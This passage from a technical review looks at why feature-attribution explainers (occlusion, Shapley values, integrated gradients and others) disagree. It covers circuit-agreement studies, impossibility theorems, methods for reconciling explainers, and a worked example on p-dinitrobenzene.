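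There are two reasons for doubt. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only about 51% of prompts. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one, that is no better than guessing, and two circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the full model uses. The circuits also came from different methods of replacing the removed signals. If each circuit ran with its own method, even two identical sets of edges could make different errors.

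The choice of prompts could matter even more. Mahale explains that the random seed selects the prompts, and about 80% of the pairs have different seeds. If the test matched prompts from different samples by position, kappa would be close to zero for those pairs by construction. The paper doesn't say that all the circuits ran on the same prompts. Kappa is near zero even for circuits that are 95% accurate, as one would expect if the prompts differed, though unrelated errors on the same prompts would produce the same result.

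Bayat Makou and colleagues also counted how often two circuits get the same examples right, and found 78–93% agreement in the four larger models. Their circuits were 88–96% accurate on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. So although this agreement is far higher than Mahale's 60%, the two studies may not conflict on this measure. Kappa tests whether circuits fail on the same examples, and two circuits could share the parts that do the copying but fail on different examples because each lacks different minor edges.

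The studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the data, kept the method, the threshold and the replacement of removed signals fixed, and studied circuits that mostly worked. Their results can show that differences between such circuits needn't reflect different mechanisms, at least for copying and for subject–verb agreement, which they tested in a smaller version of the study, but not that two analysts with different methods would find equivalent circuits. Mahale's grid does cover different methods, but it includes many circuits that may not perform the task, so a low kappa isn't enough to conclude that the working ones use different mechanisms. Testing that would require running only the accurate circuits from Mahale's grid on the same prompts, with the same replacement method, and checking whether the edges they share are enough for the task.

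## When rankings disagree, is one wrong, and what can a user do?

Two rankings that disagree can both be correct, because explainers often measure different things about the same model. A ranking is wrong if the explainer estimates its intended quantity incorrectly, but even a correct ranking can mislead a user who wants to know something else. It therefore helps users to decide what they want to know before looking at any rankings, and for some questions it is better to test the model directly.

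### The case for a single answer

A lender that turns down an applicant has to give a reason. If one explainer ranks income first and another ranks debt first, the applicant doesn't know what to change, even if both calculations are exact. The lender could also run several explainers and report whichever reason suits it best. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues argue in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) that disagreement leaves practitioners with little evidence for trusting any explanation, and that the choice of explainer would matter less if explainers agreed. Krishna and colleagues found that many practitioners fall back on a favourite method.

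These are good reasons to choose an explainer before seeing its results, but they are not reasons to treat agreement between explainers as a sign of accuracy. In the three-edge model $f = \min(1, a+b) + 0.4c$, the gradient, gradient times input and occlusion all give a and b a score of zero. A user who compared only those three would see perfect agreement and would not learn that deleting both edges lowers the output by 1.0.

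### The case for expecting disagreement

Sarpong and Commey argue that most disagreement reflects the user's choices rather than the model. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a distribution of altered inputs and a value function (the rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing).

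Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this view a mathematical basis. They show that eight common explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, the gradient and integrated gradients, all approximate the model with a linear one. The explainers differ in how they measure the error and in the altered inputs on which they fit the linear model, which Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood. Occlusion uses inputs with one part deleted, KernelSHAP uses random deletions of every size, and the gradient uses tiny changes. (Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit this description.)

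For the three-edge model, occlusion's scores amount to the linear model $1 + 0.4c$, which is exact when a or b is present but off by 1.0 when both are gone. The Shapley values amount to $0.5a + 0.5b + 0.4c$, which is exact when a and b are both present or both gone, but off by 0.5 when only one is present.

Han and colleagues prove that no explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let

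$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_x\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models that the explainer can choose from and $\ell$ is the error on input $x$. So $d$ is the largest error of the best simple model. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another on which its largest error is at least $d$. The proof relies on the fact that every simple model has an error of at least $d$ on some input, so any neighbourhood that contains this input will do. For the three-edge model, $d$ is 0.25 in absolute error, so no set of scores can predict all eight outputs more closely than that. But the bad neighbourhood may be one that nobody cares about. The theorem rules out a universally best explainer, not a best one for a particular question.

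Their experiments also show that the best explainer depends on the test. Using models of life expectancy and home-equity loans, they altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. For yes-or-no inputs, which would include the presence of an edge, they recommend explainers that work by deletion, such as LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion.

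Sarpong and Commey's principle goes too far in one respect. Two explainers that share every setting should compute the same quantity, so any disagreement left between them would be estimation error, which reveals little about the model. A deliberate difference in one setting can reveal more. Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two explainers fill in missing features the same way and differ only in how they divide up interactions, the difference between their scores for feature $i$ is

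$$\phi_1(i)-\phi_2(i) = \sum_{S\ni i,\ |S|\ge 2} w_S\,\Delta(S)$$

where $\Delta(S)$ is the pure interaction among the features in $S$, meaning the part of their joint effect that no smaller group accounts for, and the weight $w_S$ depends on the two explainers. If the scores differ, feature $i$ must interact with something.

In the three-edge model, the only interaction is between a and b, with $\Delta = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Edge a's occlusion score includes all of this interaction and its Shapley value includes half, so the two scores differ by 0.5. A feature with interactions can still get the same score from both methods, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

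To investigate a disagreement, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both methods explain the same output and score the same units. The user then compares value functions and baselines, and measures each method's estimation error against a longer run. Only if the methods match on all of this should the user report a substantive disagreement. They also propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report feature scores, which would look like this for a molecule:

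| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | the trained network, and whether the scores explain the probability or the raw class score |
| Units and display | bonds or directed edges; signed or absolute scores |
| Baseline | for example, the molecule without any bonds |
| Meaning of absence | deleted bonds or silenced messages |
| Path or sampling | how the explainer moves from the baseline to the molecule, or draws random sets of bonds |
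| Mathematical properties | for example, whether the scores add up to the change from the baseline |
| Estimation | number of samples, random seeds and spread between runs |
| Sanity check | whether randomising the network's weights changes the ranking |
| Evaluation | at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| Known problems | for example, saturation or correlated features |

Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist but don't test whether it prevents misreadings. The checklist also has no separate items for explanation size, tie-breaking or chance agreement, any of which can change the conclusion about an edge ranking.

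### Questions that a ranking can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at questions such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's approval score.

Their theorem covers explainers that are complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change from the baseline, which here is a distribution $\mu$:

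$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Some models are a sum of functions that each take a single feature. An explainer is linear if, for every such model, it gives each feature the score it would give if that feature's function were the whole model.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take every value from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$ and somewhat beyond, and the baseline has some probability in the region just outside this interval. Second, the set of possible models includes every model that behaves in the specified way inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

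Now take any two behaviours inside the interval, such as rising with income and falling with income. For any rule that guesses the behaviour from the explainer's scores,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Here specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest such probability among models with the second. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and no rule can do better than that on both.

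A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output minus its output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0, the applicant's value is 1, and the output is 0.6 at both. The score is then 0 whether the model is constant, dips to 0.4 halfway and is rising at 1, or climbs to 0.8 halfway and is falling at 1. Yet a slightly higher value would leave the first model's output unchanged, raise the second's and lower the third's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

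SHAP and integrated gradients have both completeness and linearity, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to describe this result as proof that the two properties can't coexist.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that SHAP fails for most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. The test suited these three methods, since it changed each feature by at most 10% of its range, and the gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes.

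Knowing that a model is simple makes the same scores more useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs. A gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could change direction just beyond the point where the gradient was computed. It becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the gradient's size and on how quickly it can change. SHAP values are informative for decision trees with a known maximum depth, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

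Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to edges, because an edge is either present or absent and there is no interval around its value. But a score still may not answer the user's question. For example, a user can't tell from edge a's Shapley value of 0.5 that deleting a changes nothing.

A user can instead test the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues check whether the output is sensitive to a feature by trying random values of that feature. They prove that this works with enough tries if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In their example, ten features take about 20,000 model runs, while a single feature would take only a handful. A single run is enough to learn what happens without one particular edge.

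### Making explainers agree

**GRANITE**, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, divides the input space into regions where explainers agree, without changing the model. It builds a small decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the difference between two sets of scores. Suppose the model is $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages 0 and $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over all the data, the pure effect of $x_1$ is 0, because its effects for the two values of $x_2$ cancel, while its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. After a split on $x_2$, both effects are $3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ in the region where $x_2 = -1$.

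On hourly bike-rental data, one level of splits left 26–30% of the disagreement between full and pure effects on individual predictions, and three levels (up to eight regions) left 3–4%. One of the splits separated working days, when predicted rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. The original disagreement therefore came from a real pattern in the model's predictions.

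These percentages may overstate the improvement. In a region where the hour hardly varies, every explainer gives the hour a small score, so the differences between scores shrink too. Measuring the disagreement relative to the size of the scores in each region would correct for this. Using regions also changes the question from why a prediction differs from the average for all days to why it differs from the average for, say, working days.

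Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smoothly varying effects may need many regions. They tested only tabular data, where a column means the same thing in every row. Graphs would be harder because a bond in one molecule has no fixed counterpart in another.

**Consensus training** changes the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues reward a network during training if the gradient and integrated gradients give similar scores:

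$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu s + (1-\mu)p\big]$$

where $s$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of scores, $p$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights between 0 and 1. (Their printed formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement.)

On the California Housing dataset, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose for explainers that played no part in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, where chance is 50%. The table shows the accuracy on test data with $\mu = 0.75$:

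| Dataset | Ordinary network | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

The largest loss in accuracy is 2.4 percentage points, but the linear model is a better baseline than zero for judging that loss, since it is easy to explain without special training. On California Housing, the network loses about half of its advantage over the linear model at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 72% at $\lambda = 0.75$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and only the Pearson term, the network's accuracy was 80.3%, lower than the linear model's.

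It is unclear whether the explanations also became more faithful. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones, and counted how often at least one random feature reached the top five. With $\lambda = 0.5$ this happened less often in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and explainer, and more often in five, all on California Housing. For SHAP on that dataset, the share rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. The test can detect a ranking that includes noise, but it can't show whether the real features are in the right order.

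Consensus training also can't settle a disagreement about a model already in use, because it produces a different model. And a developer can train a model to have reassuring explanations without improving the model. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Slack and colleagues showing that a discriminatory model can have harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

**Averaging** the scores of different explainers gives a single ranking too, but it can hide that the explainers measure different things. For the three-edge model, the average of the occlusion scores (0, 0, 0.4) and the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) is (0.25, 0.25, 0.4). These averages don't give the effect of deleting each edge, as the occlusion scores do, or add up to the output of 1.4, as the Shapley values do. The ranking also depends on which explainers we include. Edge c comes first if we average occlusion with three explainers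 that give the Shapley values, but last if we average it with five.

Averaging repeated runs of one explainer makes more sense, because every run estimates the same quantity. But if GNNExplainer switches between two interchangeable groups of edges, the average gives both groups a middling weight and doesn't show that either group alone is enough.

Caraker and colleagues instead average SHAP values over retrained copies of a model. They report that with at least 25 copies, the order of two features flips less than 1% of the time, while interchangeable features tie. A lender can use the average to see which features its training procedure tends to rely on, but the average may not explain why an applicant was turned down, because that decision came from one copy.

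### A comparison worked on one molecule

Take p-dinitrobenzene again, with its six ring bonds and three bonds in each nitro group. Suppose a network's probability that the molecule is mutagenic is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.7\max(g_1, g_2) + 0.1r$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 1 if all three bonds of that nitro group are present and 0 otherwise, and $r$ is 1 if all six ring bonds are present and 0 otherwise. The full molecule gets 0.9. A real user wouldn't know the formula, but this invented one lets us check each step.

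We first decide which question to answer. Here, we ask what we would have to delete to bring the probability below 0.5. This question is about necessity, so fidelity+ matters more than fidelity−.

Next we give occlusion and Shapley values the same settings. Both explain the probability, score each bond as one unit, and delete bonds while leaving the atoms in place. This step has good experimental support. Han and colleagues found that the best explainer changed with how they altered the input, and Di Mauro and colleagues found a similar effect for two ways of removing edges.

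Occlusion gives each ring bond 0.1 and each nitro bond 0, because removing one nitro bond leaves the other nitro group intact. The Shapley values are 0.117 for each nitro bond and 0.017 for each ring bond. Occlusion therefore ranks all the ring bonds above the nitro bonds and the Shapley values reverse that order, although both explainers are exact.

The third step is to repeat the runs. Occlusion gives the same scores every time, but Shapley values estimated from 200 random orders vary, with a standard deviation of 0.018 for a nitro bond. That is small enough to keep the nitro bonds ahead of the ring bonds, but the order within the nitro bonds is random, so the top three form a complete nitro group in only 10% of runs. Experiments support repeating the runs for explainers that involve randomness, such as GNNExplainer. With 12 bonds, we could also avoid the randomness by calculating the Shapley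 values exactly from all 4,096 sets of bonds.

We then compare the agreement with chance. The two top-6 sets have no bonds in common. Two random sets would share three on average, and would share none in only 1 of 924 cases. The top-3 sets have none in common either, but that would happen 38% of the time by chance. So the disagreement at k = 6 is systematic, and since the settings match, Herbinger and colleagues' theorem implies that the disagreement comes from interactions between bonds. The case for comparing with chance is mostly mathematical, although Kuncheva's experiments with random rankings confirm that uncorrected overlap rises with k.

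The fifth step is to report the selections and their fidelity at several sizes:

| k | Ranking | Selection | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Occlusion | 3 ring bonds | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Shapley | 3 nitro bonds | 0 or 0.7 | 0.1 or 0.8 |
| 6 | Occlusion | all ring bonds | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Shapley | all nitro bonds | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 9 | Occlusion | all ring bonds, 3 nitro bonds | 0.1 or 0.8 | 0 or 0.7 |
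| 9 | Shapley | all nitro bonds, 3 ring bonds | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Where there are two values, the first applies if the three nitro bonds form a complete group and the second if they come from both groups. Reporting only k = 3 could make the Shapley ranking look very good or useless, depending on how the software breaks ties. Rezaei et al. and Verma et al. both found that which explainer was better changed with the size, so experiments also support this step.

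We can't answer the original question directly from either ranking, so we test the model by deleting bonds. There are only 12 bonds to delete one at a time, and 66 pairs. No single deletion brings the probability below 0.8, but deleting any of the nine pairs with one bond from each nitro group lowers it to 0.2. A graph with 500 edges has about 125,000 pairs, so a user might test only groups of edges chosen using the rankings.

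Finally, we name the edges that stay highly ranked across runs. All six nitro bonds stay in the Shapley top six, but no particular bond reliably stays in the top three. An accurate report would therefore name both nitro groups, and add that either one is enough for the prediction and that deleting one bond from each group reverses it.

This last step has the weakest experimental support. The nearest test is Parekh's work on CIRCUS, which had mixed results and covered circuits in language models rather than molecules. None of these researchers tested whether people who follow all the steps reach better conclusions than people who use only one explainer.
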